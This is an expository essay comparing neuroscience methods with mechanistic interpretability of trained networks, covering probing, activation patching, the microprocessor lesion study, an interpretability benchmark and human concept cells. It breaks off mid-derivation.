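# Neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability: what studying neurons and circuits can and cannot reveal about trained networks

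## Brains, trained networks and how each is studied

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that a person can follow. This work is needed because people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

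Neuroscientists have looked for the same kind of explanation in nervous systems for far longer, and the two fields now share methods, findings and a fair number of errors. One question keeps coming up in both: can a researcher describe a function correctly when no single part of the system carries it? (Interpretability researchers often call the parts of an artificial network "neurons". The word "unit" is safer, since it leaves "neuron" for the biological cell.)

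### How an artificial network works

A unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has set), adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$$

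For example, a unit might have inputs of 3, 1 and 2, weights of 0.5, −2 and 1, and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 1.5 − 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 1, so the unit's activation is 1. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the sum drops to −1 and the activation to 0, so the negative weight acts as an inhibitory connection.

Training sets the weights by small corrections. Suppose the right output for the original inputs was 0, and the error is the square of the difference between the actual output and the right one. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight (6, 2 and 4 here) and with the constant (2), and the training program moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.44, −2.02 and 0.96, the constant becomes −0.52, and the output falls from 1 to 0.7. A large training run does this to billions of weights over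 a vast number of examples. Nobody picks the final values, and the procedure does not favour values that people can understand.

Units come in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each possible label. Much of the early work on interpretability was done on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every location in the image, so the network has thousands of copies of a single edge detector.

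Language models use a different design, the transformer. The model first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through layers containing two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token and passes along a weighted mixture of their contents. The vector for "bat", for instance, may start out with features of both animals and sports and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and contain units like those in the example above. At the end, the model turns the last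 vector into a probability for every possible next token. Predicting the next token is also the task the model is first trained on.

Researchers call the connection between components the residual stream. It is a running vector at each position, which every head and feed-forward layer takes as input and adds its output to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components added, so an investigator can work out how much each component contributed. But because the components all share one channel, any later component can use anything an earlier one added, and the model's layout does not show which parts actually depend on which.

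A biological neuron only roughly resembles a unit in a trained network. It collects signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to the neurons downstream. A synapse's strength loosely corresponds to a weight, and the rate of spiking to an activation. But unlike a unit in a trained network, a neuron has spikes with timing, chemistry that changes how it responds, and connections that keep changing while researchers study it.

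### Four things an investigator can do

Whichever system is on the bench, there are four basic operations, and each field has its own names for them.

| Operation | In a nervous system | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | electrode recording, calcium imaging, brain scans | reading activations |
| Decode a variable from the record | decoding, multi-voxel pattern analysis | probing |
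| Disturb a part | lesion, silencing, stimulation | ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Map the wiring | connectomics | reading weights, circuit analysis |

The two fields resemble each other most closely in decoding. In both, researchers record activity while the system processes labelled examples, then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activity. Keller and Eisenmann call the linear probe, which does this on a trained network, essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which uses brain scans. But a typical scan averages over blocks of 27 cubic millimetres, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a probe gets the exact activation of every unit. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recorded activations in Llama-3-8B, a small language model, while it processed true and false statements.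 After some preprocessing, a classifier using activations from layer 12 told true statements from false ones in a test set with 94% accuracy.

Ablation disturbs a network by setting a unit or an attention head to zero (or to its average), much as a lesion disables part of a brain. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with its value from another, and no laboratory can do the same with an animal. Suppose a model answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy and "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The researcher runs the question about Italy again but overwrites one activation with its value from the question about France. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two questions. The equivalent in neuroscience would be to transplant a momentary state from one brain into another, one cell at a time.

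Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort methods by whether they only observe the network or intervene in it. Under their division, disturbance is the only one of the four methods that counts as intervention, and it is the only one that directly tests whether a part affects behaviour.

### The circuits proposal

Researchers compared networks with brains long before anyone used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over many units to work by Hinton and others in 1986. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI later made neuroscience an explicit model for method. *Zoom In* (2020) proposed treating single units, and even single weights, as worth serious investigation, much as early microscopists treated cells.

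They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations (a single unit is the simplest such direction). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which a researcher can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

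Olah and colleagues' most thoroughly studied case was a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at different angles. Some of their evidence came from standard methods in visual neuroscience. They showed the network natural images to see which ones excited each unit, drew artificial curves at varying angles, and rotated a curve to check that the response passed from one unit to the next. The rest of the evidence required access to the weights. Connections from earlier, cruder curve detectors are strongly positive along the shape of a curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the unit. They also set weights by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and the result behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test and provides much better evidence than a correlation. They acknowledge that some other, rare stimulus might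 also excite these units.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers only what it calls anecdotal support for the claim that features recur across networks. This support consists of a couple of low-level visual features seen in several image models. The paper also reports units that respond to unrelated things, and attributes them to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

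Olah returned to the biological comparison in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He had once thought the link between brains and artificial networks superficial, but changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. The note also draws on other areas of biology. It compares a unit with several unrelated meanings to a gene with several unrelated effects, and a researcher examining the inside of a network to an early anatomist performing a first dissection, who describes structure without yet having principles to organise it.

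He also notes where the comparisons fail. Methods for finding recurring patterns in gene networks assume that most possible connections are absent, but in artificial networks most are present. Repeated body segments evolved on their own, whereas engineers built the repeated weights into convolutional networks. He warns that the note favours his own work and that he might not stand by it on reflection. Its main argument also has a gap. A network and a visual cortex might both contain edge detectors because they compute in similar ways, or simply because edges are useful to anything that processes images of the world.

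### What full access gives, and what it leaves hard

The most obvious difference between the fields is that trained networks are easier to access than brains. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit in a network on millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and return later to find the same units unchanged, whereas neuroscientists lose an interesting neuron when the animal dies or the probe has to come out. Even a complete map of a brain's connections lacks the strength of each connection and often its sign, both of which are stored in a network's file. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same model, so unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 is known across the field as a car detector.

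Running a trained network again with the same weights, input and random choices gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so any larger change comes from what the experimenter altered. Damage to a network is also reversible. An experimenter can delete an attention head, measure the effect, restore the head and delete the next one in the same model, whereas a lesion study needs another animal.

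Olah wrote with image models in mind, and some of the advantages he lists carry over poorly to language models. He contrasts the roughly 150 million neurons of the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1. A small team can look at every one of those units, but not at every unit in a large language model. He also relies on gradually adjusting an image, starting from noise, to excite a unit as much as possible. Text is poorly suited to this method because it consists of discrete tokens. Outside researchers lose all these advantages when a company keeps its model's weights private.

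In 2023, Bills and colleagues tried to automate the labelling of units by having GPT-4 explain those of the much smaller GPT-2. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the explanations predicted behaviour well for more than 1,000 units but failed for the vast majority. *Trading places*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, also notes that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of units. A network of 300 units has $2^{300}$ subsets that one could silence, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks may have enough structure to be much easier to understand, but the worst case still rules out brute force as a general method, however fast each experiment becomes.

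The visual cortex lies in about the same place in everyone, so a neurosurgeon knows roughly where to find it before opening the skull. A century of research on patients and animals has also linked many other brain regions to at least a rough function. A newly trained transformer has numbered layers and heads, but the numbers don't indicate what each one does. If the same design is trained again from a different random start, the same function may end up in a different head.

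This bears on an argument that Olah made to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain. The attendee agreed about the technical advantages but thought he had misjudged an audience that wanted to understand animals (a hostile question drew applause). The inference seems too quick. Better access makes each experiment easier, but brains have a stable anatomy that helps researchers and that transformers lack, so failure to understand models need not mean failure to understand brains.

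(Correction to the last sentence above: it should begin "The inference goes too fast if it rests on access alone:".)

Over the past decade, researchers have become much better at recording from brains, at both finer and larger scales. Yet Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is still no theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour. This gives some reason for caution about how much access to a trained network's internals can reveal.

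### Localisation and distributed representation

Localising a function means assigning it to a particular part of a system, such as face recognition to a patch of cortex or name copying to an attention head. The usual evidence is that disturbing the part changes the behaviour in a specific way. The Transmitter warns that in trained networks such interventions can produce "localization illusions", which tie a function to the wrong set of parts. Researchers have also changed a specific output by editing weights outside the part to which the function had been localised.

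In a distributed representation, many neurons or units together represent something that none of them represents alone. For example, suppose a system represents an angle from straight ahead by its cosine, A, and its sine, B. If A is 0.5, the angle could be 60° or 300°, and B is needed to tell which. B therefore distinguishes left from right, but it also supplies nearly all the precision near 0°, where the cosine hardly changes. Someone who deleted B and saw the system confuse left with right might label B the left–right part and miss its second role.

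Whether a feature counts as localised depends on which parts a researcher counts. A feature that involves 500 units may still lie along a single direction, which a researcher can remove in one operation. Such a feature is distributed if the parts are units, but localised if they are directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. They cite evidence both for and against treating single units as the parts. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the details of a task from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. But Bau and colleagues found single interpretable units in image networks and changed the networks' output by manipulating them.

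### From decodable information to stable organisation

Hu and colleagues also distinguish several claims that researchers tend to conflate. The distinctions are useful because a typical experiment supports one of the claims, and researchers are then tempted to assert the next. The paper is conceptual, and nobody has shown that following its advice leads to better explanations.

A decoder shows that information is available in the recorded activity, but not whether the system uses it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. Keller and Eisenmann interpret the truth probe in Llama-3-8B as showing that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to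 middle layers, even when it goes on to answer wrongly. They may be right, but the 94% result does not establish this. Testing it would require altering the activations along the direction that the probe found and seeing whether the answers change.

If intervening on a part changes a model's outputs, the part matters causally, but its role is still open. For example, if deleting a head stops a model from completing names, the head might identify the right name, copy a name that another head identified, or merely keep the residual stream in the range that later layers need. Deleting it would cause the same failure in each case. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they have in mind and derive where the effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should not. The results of activation patching can also vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and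 scores the output.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to show how the parts work together. One example is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. The activity of neurons in a frontal motor area of both hemispheres predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each hemisphere can apparently hold the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. An experimenter who silenced one side and scored only the final choice could easily have concluded that the side hardly matters.

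Decoding is especially poor at detecting such differences. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise handwritten digits that matched on decoding measures but differed in how sharply their units were tuned, how well they handled unfamiliar inputs, and how their circuits were built.

The last distinction is between the algorithm a circuit carries out and the components that implement it. Hu and colleagues point to studies of language models in which the algorithm remained fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed. A list of attention heads would therefore be accurate for only one model at one point in its training, while a description of the algorithm would apply to the others too but would not specify which components carry out each step.

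## A microchip studied with the methods of neuroscience

Testing a method on a system that people already understand can help show which of these claims the method can support. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran seven standard neuroscience analyses on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers, and compared the results with the chip's known design.

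Jonas and Kording took the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in a 2002 critique of molecular biology whether a biologist could fix a radio. By their account, Lazebnik thought that people understand a system when they can repair a broken one. He suggested that biologists would instead collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged component went with which fault. Jonas and Kording wanted a system closer than a radio to the complexity of a nervous system.

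### The chip and its known design

A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They inferred another 1,018 of a simpler kind that did not show in the photographs. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one controls the current between the other two. A simulator based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

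Jonas and Kording used three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them. Each run covers ten seconds of a game starting up.

Engineers know exactly what the chip does in that time. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each) to an arithmetic unit and saving the sum. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the analyses would lead towards this description.

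### What the analyses returned

They began with the wiring, applying an algorithm they had written earlier to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. The algorithm sorts cells into types by what they connect to and how far apart they are. One type contained transistors that store a bit in time with the chip's clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groupings make some sense to an engineer, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groupings don't reveal a cycle of fetching and decoding. The complete wiring was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but it didn't explain what the simulation was doing.

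Next came the lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. A further 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording reject calling the last group "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on makes an adder carry a 1 into the fourth binary column even when it shouldn't. A game whose early sums all need that carry will start normally, but a game that has to add 2 and 1 before its first frame will get 11 instead of 3 and may crash. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the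 three games that does such a sum, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that does the same sum. The label therefore depends on which games are tested. For the same reason, the 1,565 transistors that made no difference may well do something that these games didn't need before the first frame.

Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning, the relation between a cell's firing rate and some property of the stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors showed strong tuning, with curves much like those in papers on visual neurons. But none of the five they present is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, and so did the brightness of the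 screen.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also measured correlations among 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Any two transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in populations of neurons and hoped to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics, even though its transistors interact in simple, known ways.

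Neuroscientists also record local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching within regions of the chip. The resulting signals had rhythms that differed between regions. Their power fell with frequency in roughly the way that some researchers take as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a critical point. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks in the power spectrum. They regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation and think they reveal little about how information flows.

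They used the same regional signals to test for directed influence with Granger causality. The method compares two predictions of a signal $Y$, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i Y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i X_{t-i} + \varepsilon'_t$$

If the second prediction has reliably smaller errors, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. Jonas and Kording used the 20 most recent time steps and a version of the test that also takes the other regions into account. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.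 Someone without the blueprint could not have told which links were correct.

The final analysis was dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals with a few. Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders as a combination of six time courses and compared each of these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Jonas and Kording chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, and they present the particularly clear pairings out of 150. Even with these favourable choices, the analysis shows only that the chip has a clock and a read–write signal, not what either is for.

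### Whether a chip is a fair test

The Economist ran a feature on the paper and called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover, according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a reply that appeared nine days after the paper. The reply points to a premise behind the large brain-simulation projects, that the brain works like a supercomputer. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* calls the paper controversial. Jonas and Kording had themselves discussed the main differences between a chip and a brain and warned against generalising too freely from one to the other.

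A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. Engineers prefer tidy modules, so the chip should have been easier to understand. The methods would work better on brains only if evolution happens to produce the kind of structure they detect. Jonas and Kording accept that tuning curves may be more informative in brains, where areas seem more strongly modular, though they suspect that this modularity may be partly an illusion. Trained networks fall somewhere between chips and brains, because people design the architecture but not the weights.

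The chip also has a clock that coordinates its activity, which helps explain why the clock dominated the dimensionality reduction. Jonas and Kording reply that oscillations in the brain may act as clocks too. This objection hardly matters for a transformer, which has no rhythm within a single pass. But the field-potential and Granger analyses are hard to apply to a transformer, because both need signals that change over time.

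The most damaging objection seems to be that transistors are poor stand-ins for neurons. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains do far more in parallel. On the chip, 44% of the lesions stopped every game, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without obvious harm (there are exceptions in worms and flies). The chip's lesion results are therefore a weak guide to what lesions would show in a mammal. The objection applies less to artificial networks, because their units combine many weighted inputs and the computation is spread across many units.

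Jonas and Kording could in principle have written small programs that made the chip repeat one operation, but they chose to use only the games because neuroscientists can't isolate a single computation in an animal so cleanly. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have meant much more if they had controlled the code the chip was running. So the experiment tests a standard set of analyses applied rather naively, and a persistent investigator with the same chip would surely have got further. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs, and they do so all the time.

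### From chips to networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better testing ground than a microprocessor because they share more basic properties with brains. The networks need not work as brains do, because a tool that gives useful insight into one animal should also do so in another, even if the two solve the task differently. Lindsay extends this reasoning to networks that do not violate the tool's assumptions. Another advantage of networks is that researchers can record every unit, so they cannot attribute what an analysis leaves unexplained to an unrecorded region or a chemical change, as neuroscientists can with brain data.

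Lindsay even sees an advantage in nobody knowing how trained networks work. An investigator who knows the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, as could easily have happened when Jonas and Kording chose six time courses. She proposes instead using the method to form a hypothesis, then running an experiment that would refute the hypothesis if it were wrong. This seems right, but finding out what a method has missed requires somebody who knows the answer.

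Some tests of this sort had already exposed problems with popular tools. Lindsay cites several studies in which the selectivity of individual units mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes one case in which Lindsay's team found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects. When they traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. The pixel-tuned transistors had shown the same problem, and its appearance in a trained network means it isn't specific to transistors.

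Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the proposal to both fields in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). They ask what neuroscience's tools would reveal about artificial networks and brains, but focus mostly on what the exercise would reveal about the tools.

### Networks with a known mechanism

To score a method as Jonas and Kording did, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the investigator knows the mechanism for certain. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could do well on them and fail on a real model. InterpBench (2024) is a set of small transformers trained by gradient descent, with chosen parts forced to play the roles of the parts in a known circuit.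 Their weights are more realistic, but the tasks are still fairly simple because people had to design the circuits by hand.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of test in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained one InterpBench-type model on a well-studied task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They also tested methods on four ordinary language models whose circuits nobody knows for certain, using the same task along with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

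Their first contest was to find the connections that matter for a task. Each input comes with a fixed altered version, for example with the order of the answer options changed. The experimenters keep the connections in the proposed circuit and overwrite all the others with values from the altered input. They then compute a faithfulness score:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

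Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would be right for the altered input, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything overwritten. For example, if $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything overwritten and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report its average distance from 1, so 0 is a perfect score. For the model with the answer key, they instead report how well a method ranks true connections above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

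| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names (lower) | Llama-3.1, arithmetic (lower) | Llama-3.1, hard science questions (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, several steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
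| Attribution patching, several steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Exact patching is activation patching on one connection at a time. Attribution patching uses calculus to estimate the effects of all those swaps at once, and the versions with several steps are slower but usually more accurate. A learned mask comes from training a set of switches to keep the model's behaviour with as few connections as possible. Information flow routes involve no intervention, only a comparison between what one part sends and what another receives. (The dashes mark combinations that took too much time or memory to run.)

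Most of these methods do far better than chance, so circuit-finding clearly detects something real. Exact patching, the method most similar to the single-transistor lesion, has odd results. It scores best of all the methods on GPT-2, poorly on Qwen-2.5, and worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it runs so slowly. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

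In the one model whose circuit is known, information flow routes rank the known connections as well as one of the best attribution methods does. On ordinary models, though, the circuits they find reproduce the behaviour badly. This may be a quirk of that one model, but it suggests that whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour and whether the model uses that circuit are separate questions, and on an ordinary model researchers can check only the first.

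### Finding a variable instead of a place

The benchmark's other contest comes closer to what Jonas and Kording wanted, because it tests whether a model computes with a particular intermediate quantity. For example, a person adding 17 + 25 carries a 1 from the units column, while 30 + 47 needs no carry. Mueller and colleagues run the model on 17 + 25 while overwriting the candidate features with their values from 30 + 47. If those features hold the carried 1, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted output. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

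| What the experimenters swap | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

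Distributed alignment search, the method in the top row, starts from a hypothesis about the variable and trains directions until swaps along them have the predicted effect. It usually does best, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the hypothesis to shape its features. For the carried 1, however, every method does poorly, and on Gemma-2 the results are no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues think the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that straight directions do not capture.

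The same Llama model has almost perfect circuit scores on arithmetic. The scores round to zero, the best possible value, which means that circuits with around 5% of the connections must already behave much like the full model. So researchers can identify a small share of the model that is enough for adding and subtracting, but they can't find the carrying step that the schoolbook method would require. Jonas and Kording thought they would have got further with the chip if they had known to look for adders. The researchers studying Llama did have a specific step to look for, but carrying may have been the wrong one.

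### Borrowed tools and their limits

The essay in The Transmitter that warned of localisation illusions argues more broadly that complex systems are hard to understand with neuroscience's tools, so interpretability researchers who adopt those tools take on the same difficulties. It holds that a causal explanation must at least give predictions that still hold after an intervention. For example, headaches caused by the drug L-DOPA may predict how much it relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but removing the headaches with a painkiller does not change the relief. The essay does not treat meeting this requirement as enough. The 6502 simulator shows why, since it perfectly predicts the effect of every lesion, but its user still has to make sense of 3,510 switches.

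The evidence mostly supports the essay on the tools that interpretability researchers actually borrowed. Selectivity was misleading both on the chip and in image networks, and disturbing one part at a time gave erratic results in both settings. Principal components, a standard form of dimensionality reduction, generally did no better in the benchmark than individual units. The essay also warns that such summaries can describe a model well on familiar data but fail on a new kind of input.

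But the best methods in the benchmark have no real counterpart in animal research. Attribution patching requires the exact rate at which the output changes with each activation, and alignment search requires many precise swaps between two runs of the same system. Their success suggests that some of neuroscience's limits come from restrictions on what experimenters can do to an animal, so the essay's pessimistic conclusions may not apply to methods designed for networks.

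*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and discarding components whose contributions were unstable. They also got substantially better at locating variables by allowing nonlinear transformations of the activations instead of only straight directions. These transformations might help with cases like the carried 1, but they also give the method more freedom to construct the variable the researcher hoped to find, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model was already using that variable.

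## Neurons that respond to one person: concept cells and image-text models

In the microchip, a transistor's tuning to screen brightness did not reveal its function. Tuning is harder to dismiss in a human neuron that fires for photographs of an actress, a drawing of her and her written name, because these have almost nothing in common except the person they refer to. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells. They are probably the best case for assigning a concept to a single cell, and researchers have since found something similar in an artificial network.

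### Recordings from eight patients

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in eight people whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures started, placing them solely according to medical need. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up spikes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

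In the first session, usually in the morning, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The researchers quickly checked which pictures had made a neuron fire, then ran a second session with three to eight different views of the subject of each of those pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face.

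The wires picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small clusters of neurons whose spikes the researchers could not separate. Only 132 of these neurons and clusters responded to any picture, by a strict criterion of firing more than five standard deviations above the resting rate. On average, each of the 132 responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

One neuron in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for each photograph of Jennifer Aniston on her own and was nearly silent for most of the other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired for Halle Berry, including when she was dressed as Catwoman, and for a drawing of her and her written name, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. A cluster of neurons in a third recording responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the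 opera house, so the response seems to have depended on what the patient thought the building was.

To test whether such cases were due to chance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well each signal separated all the views of one subject from the remaining pictures, and compared this with 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures as a null model. Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 separated a real subject better than any random set, and for 38 of those the subject was a person. Eight signals responded to a person and to that person's written name but to no other name. This full pattern, which made the study famous, appeared in less than 1% of all recorded signals.

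### One cell for each concept

The idea that the brain might have a dedicated cell for each thing it recognises is much older than these recordings. Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells in 1967. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga groups them with William James's pontifical neurons, Horace Barlow's cardinal cells and Jerome Lettvin's grandmother cells, which would fire only for one's grandmother. Barlow thought that a small proportion of cells are active at the upper levels of the brain's hierarchy and that each conveys a lot of information, which doesn't require one cell per concept.

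Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, neurons that each respond to only one person or object. Some of the neurons they recorded responded to more than one person, and others might have done so if shown more pictures, since half an hour of recording can test only a tiny fraction of what a person can recognise. The researchers also pointed out that they had found responsive neurons far more often than they would expect if each neuron responded to only one concept, because they would then almost never have happened to show the right picture.

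A rough calculation suggests that these neurons respond to more than one thing each. If a patient can recognise 20,000 things and every neuron responds to exactly one of them, the chance that a given neuron's concept is among the 88 pictures in an average session is 88/20,000, or 0.44%. An average session had 42 signals (treated here as single neurons), so the researchers should have found about 42 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.18 responsive neurons per session, or one every five or six sessions. They found about eight per session. Having thousands of neurons for each concept wouldn't change the estimate, because each neuron would still respond to only one thing in 20,000.

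Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked in the other direction, from the recordings to the fraction of all stimuli that a neuron responds to. They call this fraction the sparseness, $a$. A grandmother cell would have $a = 1/20{,}000$ in the example above, and a neuron in a fully distributed code would have $a = 1/2$. If a neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

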